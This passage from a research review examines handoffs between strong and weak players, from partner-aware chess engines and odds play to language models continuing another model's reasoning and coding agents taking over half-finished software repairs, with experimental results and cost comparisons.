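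- Attack: ½ × 80 + ½ × (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20) = 59%.
- Quiet move: ½ × 65 + ½ × 60 = 62.5%.

An engine that plans as though it will make every move itself attacks, and costs its team 3.5 points.

The other game is hand and brain, a variant that people also play. The strong engine, as the brain, names a type of piece, and the weak engine, as the hand, chooses a move with it. If M(a | s, p) is the probability that the hand plays move a in position s after hearing piece p, the value of naming that piece is

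Q(s, p) = Σ M(a | s, p) V(s, a), summed over the legal moves with p.

V(s, a) is the team's chance of winning after the move. Say the best move is a knight move worth 70%, but the hand finds it only 40% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move worth 30%. Naming the knight is then worth 46%. If the rook has two sensible moves, worth 60% and 55%, naming the rook is worth at least 55% whichever one the hand picks. The brain never moves a piece itself, so it depends on the hand for every step of a plan.

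### Three partner-aware agents

Hamade and colleagues built partner-aware agents in three ways. The first agent searched possible continuations as Leela does, but used a model of the weak player to focus on positions that player was likely to produce. The second looked ahead over who might move next and chose the move with the best average result, much like the calculation above. The third was trained further on shared games, so it could learn from final results which positions suit the team, even when the effects come too late for a short look-ahead to detect.

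These agents did better than Leela in the shared games even though they were weaker in ordinary chess, so greater strength cannot explain their success. Leela was trained to be the best player, and what it learned was different from what its team needed.

Playing the kind of moves Maia plays is not enough to make an engine a good partner, though similarity is a more plausible rival explanation. The engine most similar to Maia is Maia itself, and a team of two Maias should do badly against a team in which Leela makes half the moves. A good partner has to keep most of its strength and give up only the moves that the team cannot follow up.

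How cautious the engine should be depends on the partner. In the invented example, if the quiet move's value stays the same, the attack becomes the better choice once the partner finds the follow-up more than about 42% of the time. With a partner who finds it 60% of the time, the attack is worth 68%, and an engine that still plans for the weaker partner loses 5.5 points.

### Helping a partner or trapping an opponent

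The opposing team also has a weak member, so a partner-aware agent can win without helping its partner at all. Suppose a third move sets a trap. The strong opponent sees through it, which leaves the team with a 50% chance of winning. The weak opponent falls into it 80% of the time, which raises the chance to 90%. A coin decides which opponent replies, so the trap is worth

½ × 50 + ½ × (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50) = 66%.

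The trap is the worst of the three moves if strong engines play the whole game, but the best in the shared game. This calculation does not depend on the partner.

A move can also help the agent indirectly if it leads, several moves later, to a kind of position in which the opponents' weak player makes more mistakes than the agent's partner. Complications alone are no advantage when the two teams' partners are equally weak, because both will make more mistakes.

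The share of games won cannot separate these effects, so researchers have to compare the weak players' errors after the agent's moves with their errors after Leela's moves in the same positions. Fewer errors by the partner would suggest that the agent helps, and more errors by the weak opponent would suggest that it sets traps. Only the gain from helping the partner would carry over to uses outside chess, since a nurse or programmer who takes over unfinished work seldom faces an opponent who can be tricked.

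### How well Maia stands in for a person

Maia's skill level is fixed and known, and an agent partnered with it can consult an exact copy of its policy. A human partner's skill is neither fixed nor exactly known, and the agent has no exact copy of how that person chooses moves. Ratings give an estimate of a chess player's skill, with a 200-point lead meaning an expected score of about 76%, but two people with the same rating can have different weaknesses.

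The original Maia was also inconsistent in modeling how play changes with skill. The chance of finding the correct move should rise steadily with a player's rating, but *Maia-2* (2024) reports that the original Maia's predictions followed this pattern in only 1% of a random sample of positions. The figure was 27% for Maia-2, a single model that covers all levels. An agent that works well with one version of Maia and fails with a slightly stronger one may therefore be reacting to quirks of the models as well as to the difference in skill.

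People's level of play also changes during a game. *Ailed* (2026) points out that models of human play usually imitate a fixed level and do not explain why a player departs from it as the game goes on. The engine in Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, imitates which moves people choose, how long they think and when they resign. Modelling thinking time could help a partner-aware agent, because a partner who is short of time is in effect a weaker finisher.

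People can also try to work out the reasons for the strong engine's choices. A person who hears "knight" in hand and brain may work out why the brain said it and find a move they would otherwise have missed, or they may guess wrong. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 players share hand-and-brain games with Maia. They studied when people switch roles and did not test a partner-aware engine.

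### Moves chosen for human players

In the closest test with people, the engine chooses one move and the player plays the rest of the game. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to choose that move. Stockfish, a top engine, picked the best move assuming perfect play afterward. The other method, Valuemax, picked the move with the highest predicted result if a human with the player's rating continues the game.

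Narayanan and colleagues built the human model by training a Leela network on 256 million positions from online games by players rated 400 to 2800, with the rating as an input. They first simulated single interventions at 100,000 random positions for each of five ratings and used the human model to finish the games. Valuemax beat Stockfish at every level, by over 2 points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. The test favours Valuemax, because it chose its moves using the same model that simulated the player finishing the game.

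In simulations of whole games, the assistant could step in repeatedly. For players rated 800, Valuemax remained better than Stockfish even when the assistant made up to half the moves. For players rated 2400, it was better only when the assistant made up to about 5% of them. As the assistant steps in more often, Valuemax's assumption that the human makes all the later moves becomes less accurate, and Stockfish's assumption of perfect continuation becomes more accurate.

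Twenty players recruited from local chess clubs then played 600 games. In each game, the player took over after a move from Stockfish, Valuemax or, as a baseline, ordinary human play, and finished the game against the human model. Players rated under 2000 won significantly more often after Valuemax's moves than after either alternative. Valuemax's lead over Stockfish was more than 35 points at the lowest level, but the two did equally well at the highest.

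Those differences are much larger than we should expect in ordinary games, because the researchers chose 100 positions where their model predicted a lead of at least 20 points for Valuemax. Smaller gaps would have been impractical to detect. If players won about half their games, detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take roughly 6,000 games with each strategy, and a gap of 0.3 points would take hundreds of thousands.

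The model had predicted the same 20-point lead among the strongest players, but they showed no difference. They apparently followed up Stockfish's moves better than the model predicted. Selecting positions with a large predicted gap also tends to select the model's mistakes, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the weakest players showed a larger gap than predicted.

This is good evidence that the best move for a perfect finisher can be the wrong one for an actual person, but weaker evidence that Valuemax helps people play well. Its predictions include the mistakes of a human-like opponent, and the players in the study faced such an opponent, so some of its moves may have won by setting traps. The players also could not refuse or misunderstand the move, so advice that a person has to accept first could work less well.

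### Engines tuned to a weaker opponent

Chess programmers have applied the same idea to the opponent. Most engines assume that the opponent will find the best reply. *Giraffe* (2015) explains this as caution, because a move that relies on a mistake is risky if the opponent does not make it. But the assumption also means missing some chances. In Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a tactic that wins immediately at least half the time against anyone but leaves the player well behind if it fails. The tactic is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but accepting a slightly worse endgame may be the safer way to beat a weak one. The paper's program, Obscuro, deliberately ignores who its opponent is.

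Assuming a perfect opponent hurts play most in odds chess, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The position is lost against perfect defence, so an engine that assumes such defence has little basis for choosing between moves. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes an early remedy, a "contempt" setting that adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw or loss for the players' difference in rating. It worked reasonably well with a knight missing. Play deteriorated with more pieces gone, and according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network behaved as if missing bishops were still on the board.

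The developers then trained a network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, in an unofficial match with 15 minutes per player and 10 seconds added per move. Partner-aware agents are trained in a similar way, but with the human-like player as a partner instead of an opponent.

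The clearest evidence comes from changing only the search. Leela explores a tree of possible moves and spends more effort on those that look better for whichever side is to move. The longer it searches, the better the replies it expects. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) stops the simulated opponent from improving while Leela's own moves continue to improve. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search freezes the share of visits that each reply has received and samples later replies in those proportions.

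Suppose the opponent has a natural reply that leaves Leela with a 90% chance of winning and a hidden one that leaves it with 20%. At first, 60% of the visits go to the natural reply. An ordinary search eventually finds the hidden reply and values Leela's move at close to 20%. If the shares are frozen at 60% and 40%, the value is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62%.

Joshi tested both searches without Leela's queen against a fixed opponent:

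| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search wins | Search-contempt wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, 25 times as much thinking time made Leela play worse, because it planned for an opponent increasingly unlike the one it faced. The extra time made Leela play better when the opponent's replies were held fixed. Joshi also reports that Leela gained about 150 rating points against people online after this change.

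Even grandmasters now lose to Leela at large odds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost one blitz match by 14 to 2 with an extra knight and another by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook. These results combine better networks, search and hardware, so they do not measure the value of modelling the opponent, but they show how much a nominally winning position depends on who has to win it. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize for a positive score, with 20 points to 14. Keith Arkell did not come close, despite his success with rook and bishop against rook.

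Part of the opponent's weakness is lack of time. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against some of the world's top 50 players. In Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela still played at blitz speed, but its opponents, club players and masters, had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts its performance rating there at 2321. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5.

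Leela's performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2417, higher than against the whole field. The organisers of the bots say this is usual. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows a draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, even though Leela might have beaten them if it had played on. Stronger players continue and sometimes lose.

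## Models that continue another model's reasoning or conversation

A language model that continues another model's half-written solution can work from the text alone, much as a chess player can continue a game from the current position. It can read the question and every line so far, and it doesn't have to deal with the edited files or altered environment that a coding agent would leave behind. But it has to work with lines it might never have written itself.

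Most experiments on this share a design. Researchers have model A start a task, cut its text at some point and let model B continue. If S(A→B) is the share of tasks that end well, two comparisons are useful:

- S(A→B) − S(B→B) is what B gains or loses by continuing A's text instead of its own.
- S(A→B) − S(A→A) is the change in the result when B finishes A's work instead of A.

Suppose A alone solves 70% of problems, B alone solves 40%, and B solves 50% when it continues A's work. A's start then raises B's success rate by 10 points, but having B finish instead of A lowers the success rate by 20 points. On average, B's success rate should not change when it resumes its own text, so its score from working alone can be used for S(B→B). If researchers use only starts from solutions that A went on to get right, the results will look better than those of a real handoff, when nobody yet knows whether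 the start is sound.

### Recovering from a misleading insertion

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on "off-trajectory" reasoning, their term for reasoning that continues from text the model would not have produced itself. They gave the models either a bad start or a good one.

The test with a bad start measures "recoverability". It takes a model's own solution to a mathematics problem and cuts it at the beginning or 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the way through. The cut is followed by a short phrase of the kind models use to correct themselves, then the first fifth of the model's reasoning about a different problem. A model that continues the inserted reasoning will answer the wrong question. The main comparison uses 200 problems that every model had solved eight times out of eight, so a lack of mathematical ability is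 unlikely to explain a failure.

On average, the models still solved 74.9% of these problems. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and recovery rate is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. On programming problems, the three best solvers recovered only 41 to 48% of the time.

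| Model | Benchmark average | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, insertion at the start | The same, keeping the model's first paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% |

Insertions at the very start did the most damage. Models usually open by restating the question, and when Li and Goyal left that first paragraph in place, 12 of the 15 models recovered at least 83.5% of the time on average. The restatement added no information, since the question was already in the prompt, but it seems to help a model keep track of which problem it is solving.

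Most of the models did about equally well whether the insertion came from another model or from themselves. AM-Thinking-32B, for instance, recovered 33.9% of the time. But in real use, a model that hands over its reasoning seldom switches to a different problem. It is more likely to make a subtle mistake in the right one, such as a wrong sign, and the model that continues the work may miss this even if it can detect a change of subject.

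### Building on a stronger model's reasoning

To test the effect of a good start, Li and Goyal chose mathematics problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They then started the model's reasoning with the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-235B. They call success at solving the problem from there "guidability". Ten models were tested, because the five strongest had failed too few problems to be included.

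On problems that were this hard for all ten models, no model solved more than 9.2% on average over the four lengths. The best result with 80% of the guide's solution was 14.2%. The models might have solved some of these problems without a guide, since a problem counted as this hard even if the model had solved it once.

The 9.2% ceiling depends on this choice of problems. When each model worked on its own list of failures, success rates ranged from 19.7 to 35.0%, averaging 26.7%. But 18.6% of the guides in this larger set already contained the correct answer, and the models sometimes rejected it and went on to a wrong one.

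The programming results look better, with success rates of up to 47.3% on the shared problems. To find out how much the models added, Li and Goyal ended the reasoning right after the guide's text and made each model answer immediately. On the problems each had failed, seven models averaged about 41% without further reasoning and 47% with it. Most of their apparent skill at continuing came from solutions the guide had already largely worked out. When given 80% of the guide's text, three of the seven did slightly better without further reasoning.

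Li and Goyal conclude that the models' own ability limits them, rather than the unfamiliar text. They base this on problems the models could already solve every time, where the models still succeeded in at least 98% of cases after a guide's start. This shows that a correct start in another model's style does little harm. It is weaker evidence about whether style limits how much a guide helps, because a model can solve an easy problem while ignoring the guide.

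### How training changes the finisher

The 15 models differ in many ways, so to look for causes, Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models on solutions by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. They used only solutions with correct answers. The resulting models were about equally good at mathematics and at using guides, but those trained on AM-Thinking's solutions recovered from insertions significantly less often, as AM-Thinking itself does. Training only on solutions with correct answers is therefore not enough to prevent a model from learning this weakness.

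Reinforcement learning reversed much of the damage when Li and Goyal rewarded the models trained on AM-Thinking's solutions for correct answers in their own attempts. Recovery rose by 15 to 29 percentage points and caught up with that of the other students, while benchmark scores rose by only 5 to 8 points. Li and Goyal suggest that a model trained only on successful solutions never learns what to do after a wrong turn, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

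They also compared training on 600 to 800 selected examples with training on more than 8,000. Models trained on the small sets did not always recover worse, but saved versions with similar benchmark scores differed widely in recovery. Choosing between two such versions as a finisher would require testing them on unfinished work.

### Reading off the answer or continuing the argument

Guides that contain the answer are a problem for any experiment of this kind. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reasoning that Travels*. They split each solution from three models into ten parts and gave four weaker models increasingly long beginnings. In one version the weaker model had to answer immediately, and in the other it could reason further first.

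Finishers nearly matched the senders when given the whole solution. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, finishers solved 16 to 46% of the problems alone and senders solved 70 to 84%. Receiving the whole solution reduced the average gap to 0.17 points. When finishers received partial solutions and had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first successes on AIME came only after the sender had written down the answer, but when they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the sender had written it down.

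The second figure overstates the sender's help because it can include problems that the finisher could solve alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at 494 beginnings that did not contain the answer but led to success on a problem the finisher had failed alone. About half supplied an approach, such as a useful way to set up the equations, and about half supplied intermediate results. A language model classified them, and the researchers agreed with it in 42 of the 50 cases they checked.

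The pattern changes with the task. In logic puzzles, where the answer is a grid of entries, models that had to answer at once had typically been shown 83% of the correct entries by the time they first succeeded, compared with 38% for models that could reason further. On multiple-choice questions about specialist knowledge, most first successes came before the answer had appeared, even when the models had to answer at once, because they often had enough knowledge already.

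Agreement among finishers can also indicate when the sender has done enough. Cheng and colleagues simulated stopping the sender once four finishers had given the same answer at two successive cuts. On AIME, with further reasoning allowed, this used 74% of the sender's text and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points compared with the sender working alone. The reduction in text doesn't account for the computation used by the four finishers.

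In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic than Li and Goyal. They used 128 rollouts to score each partial solution. The small Qwen3-0.6B model improved clearly on AIME when given as little as 20% of a solution by Qwen3-32B. It also benefited from partial solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, a model from another developer. They conclude that an early insight can make previously unsolved problems solvable.

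The two results are compatible. Bachmann and colleagues report accuracy on a whole competition, where some guidance can be enough for problems a model can almost solve. Li and Goyal's 9.2% applies to problems that ten models almost always failed. Even in their experiment, models given the first 20% of a guide's solution solved 11 to 21% of the problems on their own lists of failures, more often than the answer had already appeared in that 20%.

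Which line helps also depends on the weaknesses of the model that finishes. In one of Bachmann and colleagues' examples, a small Qwen model has to work out how long a walk takes, including a stop for coffee. Setting up two equations and solving for the walking speed raised its chance of success only a little. The model had more trouble putting that speed back into an equation to find the length of the stop, though most people would find this easier than solving for the speed.

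### Whether a shared family helps

Models from one developer often share training data and style, so they might be better at finishing each other's work. Lu, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, tested this on 5,000 MATH problems. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B began the solutions, and a smaller model from each family (Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B) each continued the beginnings from both. Lu and colleagues cut each solution at 25, 50 and 75% of its total log-probability, which measures the first model's confidence in its wording.

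They conclude that belonging to the same model family is decisive. But they mostly compare the results with the sender's accuracy, which makes a weak finisher look like an incompatible one. The table instead compares each finisher with its score working alone, which was 36.3% for the small Gemma and 47.8% for the small Llama.

| Cut | Small Gemma after Gemma | Small Gemma after Llama | Small Llama after Gemma | Small Llama after Llama |
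|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +5.5 points | −0.1 | −4.2 | −5.6 |
| 50% | +13.6 | +2.2 | +5.5 | −1.5 |
| 75% | +19.0 | +5.7 | +16.0 | +2.3 |

The small Llama did better when it continued Gemma's partial reasoning than when it continued the large Llama's, at every cutoff point tested. Gemma was the more accurate of the two, at 68.1% against 60.8%, and its accuracy seems to have mattered more than whether the models came from the same family.

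A smaller family effect may remain. At the 25% cut, the small Gemma scored 5.6 points higher when the sender was Gemma instead of Llama, while the small Llama scored only 1.4 points higher. The 4.2-point difference is consistent with each finisher coping somewhat better with its own family's text. It is 4.4 points at the middle cut and disappears at the last one. The losses at the first cut could also come from the format, because the finisher received the unfinished solution as part of the user's request and not as its own reasoning.

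Other evidence on model families is mixed. Bachmann and colleagues found that reasoning transferred better within a family. In Li and Goyal's guided test, Qwen3-1.7B did worse with Qwen3-235B than with either of the other guides, even though Qwen3-235B is a larger model from the same family and its solutions had helped to train Qwen3-1.7B. But each guide covered a different set of problems, so this result may be weak evidence about compatibility.

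### Accurate senders that leave little to build on

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the better solver was also the better sender. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found a weak tendency for better solvers to be worse senders. The study collected 84,396 solutions by 12 reasoning models to mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continued each solution from many points, and each sender's score was the small models' average accuracy over those points.

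GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy as a solver, at 81%, but ranked eleventh of 12 as a sender. OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth as a solver and second as a sender. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions, as both were among the four best solvers and they ranked first and third as senders.

One likely reason is that a strong model can skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Longer solutions were generally more useful, which fits this explanation, but the negative correlation was still −0.37 after the researchers controlled for length. They also used only correct solutions to problems that all the large models had solved, so their scores measure how useful a sender's correct reasoning is to the model that continues it, not how often the sender reasons correctly. A sender that is harder to follow but right more often could still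 be the better choice in practice.

The ranking of senders hardly depended on the finisher. The rankings with Phi and Llama as finishers had a correlation of 0.90, and several somewhat stronger finishers produced largely the same ranking as Phi. If this held generally, a sender could write for weaker finishers without knowing which one would take over. But most of these finishers were small and weaker than most of the senders. A strong finisher might produce a different ranking because it can fill in the missing steps itself.

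### Switching models before the last reply

In a conversation, the model that finishes the task inherits earlier answers as well as reasoning. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested all 81 ordered pairs of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first model in each pair wrote every reply except the last, which the second model wrote. The study compared the results with conversations that the second model handled from the start.

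The experiments used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage that stays in view, and the score measures how many words its last answer shares with the correct one. In Multi-IF, each of three requests adds rules, such as a format to follow or words to include, and the conversation succeeds only if it satisfies all of them.

Switching models partway through a conversation changed success on Multi-IF by between −8 and +13 percentage points, and scores on CoQA by about 4 points in either direction. Of the 72 switches on each benchmark, 16 on Multi-IF and 18 on CoQA had a significant effect at the 95% level, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The effect also depended on which model came first. On Multi-IF, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.6 points worse after GPT-5 nano's replies than after its own, but GPT-5 nano did 9.6 points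 better after Claude Haiku's.

A capable sender often helped a weak finisher. GPT-5 nano gained 13.1 points on Multi-IF when Claude Sonnet wrote the earlier replies. Part of this gain may come from Sonnet's own replies, because the score also reflects how well they followed the rules. On CoQA, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 4.5 points when GPT-5 nano wrote the earlier answers, although DeepSeek could have checked the passage. Khraishi and colleagues think finishers sometimes stay consistent with earlier answers instead of going back to the source.

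They summarise the effect of each switch with the formula

Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε(A, B).

Here μ is the average effect of a switch, α_A is the influence of sender A, β_B is how well finisher B handles other models' replies, and ε is whatever is specific to the pair. Without ε, the senders would rank in the same order for every finisher. The formula without ε accounts for 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

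This may understate how much the pair matters. Much of the explained variation can come from β_B, which does not affect which sender suits a given finisher. GPT-5 nano, for example, gained at least 6 points on Multi-IF from every other sender. Claude Sonnet was a better sender than GPT-5.2 by 2.5 points when GPT-5 nano finished, but worse by 4.6 points when GPT-5 mini did. With 200 conversations, differences of this size could be noise, so we cannot tell from this experiment how often the best sender changes with the finisher.

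α correlated at about 0.6 between the two benchmarks, but β at only about 0.2. A model that handles inherited answers about a passage well may therefore handle inherited formatting rules badly.

### Newer models and misleading plans

Most of these results come from small or older models. Li and Goyal's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and the two main models that Roytburg and colleagues used to finish tasks date from 2024. The strongest models are harder to test, partly because their developers usually provide only summaries of their reasoning, so outside researchers cannot cut the original reasoning short and give it to another model to continue.

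*Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2. The models received a written plan instead of a partial solution, so the test is similar to the others but not equivalent. For each task, another model wrote a useful plan and a plausible but misleading one. Other plans began well and then either stopped or became misleading.

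Good plans helped in eight of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and bad plans hurt in all 12. In ten of the 12, a plan that turned bad was worse than one that stopped at the same point, so an incomplete plan is usually safer than one completed with bad advice. Gemini and DeepSeek both solved 76.7% of the mathematics problems without a plan, but a bad plan lowered Gemini's score by 43.3 points and DeepSeek's by only 10.0. Even newer models that score equally without a plan can therefore respond very differently to bad guidance. The smaller differences are less certain because most of the scores appear to rest on 30 tasks each, which makes one task worth 3.3 points.

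Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on correct solutions paired with misleading plans. Before this training, a bad plan lowered the model's score on AIME problems by 20.0 points and a good plan raised it by 13.3. Afterward, a bad plan lowered the score by only 6.7 points, but a good plan also lowered it, by 3.3. With further reinforcement learning, good plans raised the score by 6.7 points and bad ones lowered it by 16.7. Each change amounts to only a few problems, but the trade-off makes sense, because a model that sees only bad plans in training can do well by ignoring all plans, including good ones.

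## Agents that take over unfinished work

A coding agent that takes over a half-finished repair inherits edited files as well as text. It can ignore bad reasoning in the text, but a bad edit stays in the program until someone undoes it. In several experiments from 2026, a second model continues working in an environment that the first has already changed, and the researchers vary what they tell it about the earlier work.

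### Changing models in the middle of a repair

Ganz and colleagues tested two pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with tests that decide whether a repair works. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched from the weaker model to the stronger and from the stronger to the weaker, at seven points from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps the first model takes on tasks of similar difficulty. The second model always received the edited files, along with either the full record, a summary written by the first model, a summary it wrote itself from the record, or only a notice that a previous agent had worked on the task.

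Their main measure is the share of the gap between the two models that a handoff recovers:

recovered share = 100 × (R − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak).

R is the success rate with the handoff, and the other two terms are each model's success rate working alone on the same tasks. Opus succeeded 69.2% of the time when it continued from Haiku's full record, compared with 60.7% for Haiku alone and 79.2% for Opus alone. The recovered share is 8.5/18.5, or 46%. The published figure is 47% because Ganz and colleagues calculate the share at each switch point and average the results. The share for the GPT pair is 36%.

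The table gives success rates and average costs per task. A model's solo results differ between the two directions because each comparison includes only tasks that the first model was still working on when the switch happened.

| Condition | Haiku, then Opus | Luna, then Sol | Opus, then Haiku | Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
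| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| First model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Second model's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
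| Restart with stronger model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 | – | – |

The costs in the restart row include both the discarded work and a fresh run by the stronger model. Ganz and colleagues calculated them from existing runs, which is reasonable because a fresh run does not depend on the discarded work. For the Claude pair, restarting was 71 cents cheaper than continuing from the full record, and the solve rate was 10 points higher. For the GPT pair, restarting cost 15 cents more than continuing from the full record, but the solve rate was 16 points higher. Compared with passing on the files alone, restarting the GPT pair's tasks cost one cent more and had a solve rate 4 points higher.

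Handing work to the weaker model worked better. When Haiku continued from Opus's full record, it closed half of its gap to Opus, and the combination cost only 10 cents more than Haiku alone. Luna closed 79% of its gap to Sol, but that combination cost 41 cents, only 6 cents less than Sol alone.

These figures also show what the first model's steps were worth to each finisher. Inheriting Haiku's edits without the record lowered Opus's success rate by 6.8 points compared with starting from the original files, and adding the record lowered it by another 3.2. Luna's edits lowered Sol's rate by 4.0 points, and the record lowered it by another 12.2. When the models switched roles, both the edits and the record helped. Opus's edits raised Haiku's rate by 6.3 points and the record added 4.7, while Sol's edits raised Luna's rate by 11.8 points and the record added 5.6. Haiku's edits and record together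 lowered Opus's rate by 10 points but had little effect when Haiku itself finished the task.

Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, but the effects of the record are too large to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. The 95% interval for the benefit of removing the record is 1.3 to 5.0 points for Opus and 9.2 to 15.4 points for Sol.

### Why a record can mislead a stronger finisher

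Ganz and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's record hinders a stronger finisher, for instance by committing it to the weaker model's errors, while a stronger model's record guides a weaker finisher. A simpler possible explanation is that the finisher mistakes the record for its own work, since nothing in it shows that the model changed. They tested this by adding a message that a different model had done the earlier work. Opus's success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so this confusion explains little of the loss.

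For this pair, the harm seems to come from what Luna concluded rather than from the length of its record, although a long record may distract a model whatever it contains. A summary removes most of the length and keeps the conclusions. Luna's summary left Sol at 68.8%, hardly better than the full record, while removing both the length and the conclusions raised Sol to 79.7%. Luna had also taken only about ten steps before the switch. Sol's step counts fit this explanation. It took about 7 steps after receiving the full record, 15 after receiving only the files, and 17 when it worked from scratch. With the record, Sol apparently relied on Luna's investigation where it would otherwise have done its own.

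In the Claude pair, by contrast, Opus took about 27 steps with or without the record, and it did nearly as well with Haiku's summary as with the files alone. Haiku had taken about 47 steps before Opus took over, so the record's length may matter more here. Length certainly affected the cost, since each of Opus's steps cost 2.2 times as much with the full record as with Haiku's summary.

If a weaker model's wrong turns are what hinder the model that takes over, inheriting more of them should make the result worse. With the full record, Opus recovered 57% of the gap at the three earliest switch points but 39% at the four latest, and Sol's share fell from 44% to 30%. However, later switches also leave less time to correct course, and they select for tasks that take the weaker model longer.

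The explanation does not hold for every kind of task. Ganz and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user reveals the requirements one at a time. There, the Claude pair recovered 86% of the gap when the stronger model finished and 31% when the weaker one did. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap after taking over from Luna. They attribute these results to when the information arrives. A software fault comes with its full description, so a weak model can settle on a wrong diagnosis early. In the conversations, only the last model sees the complete request, and in a web search the pages already found remain useful. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, neither the conversations nor the searches leave edited files behind. Even in the searches, Luna's 23 steps saved Sol only three steps, and restarting was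 cheaper.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, checked the effect of the record with other models and tasks. Their weaker model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the stronger ones were GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The second model received the full record either in its prompt or as a log file it could search. When a stronger model took over, the log file gave a higher success rate in ten of 12 comparisons, by up to 14 points, with one tie and one loss. When Qwen took over from Kimi or GLM, the prompt version was better in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. When Qwen took over from Sol, the log file was better in three of four. Li, Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because Sol's record leaves out most of its reasoning and so gives Qwen less guidance.

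Their results favor starting with the weak model more than those of Ganz and colleagues do. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, Sol solved 70.8% after taking over from Qwen at 30% of Qwen's usual run, compared with 68.1% alone, but cost fell by only 6.1%. Starting with the strong model saved far more. When GLM handed over to Qwen at 30% of its run, the pair matched GLM's solo success rate of 61.1% at 82.4% lower cost. That saving counts Qwen's share of the work as free because Qwen can run on the user's own machine.

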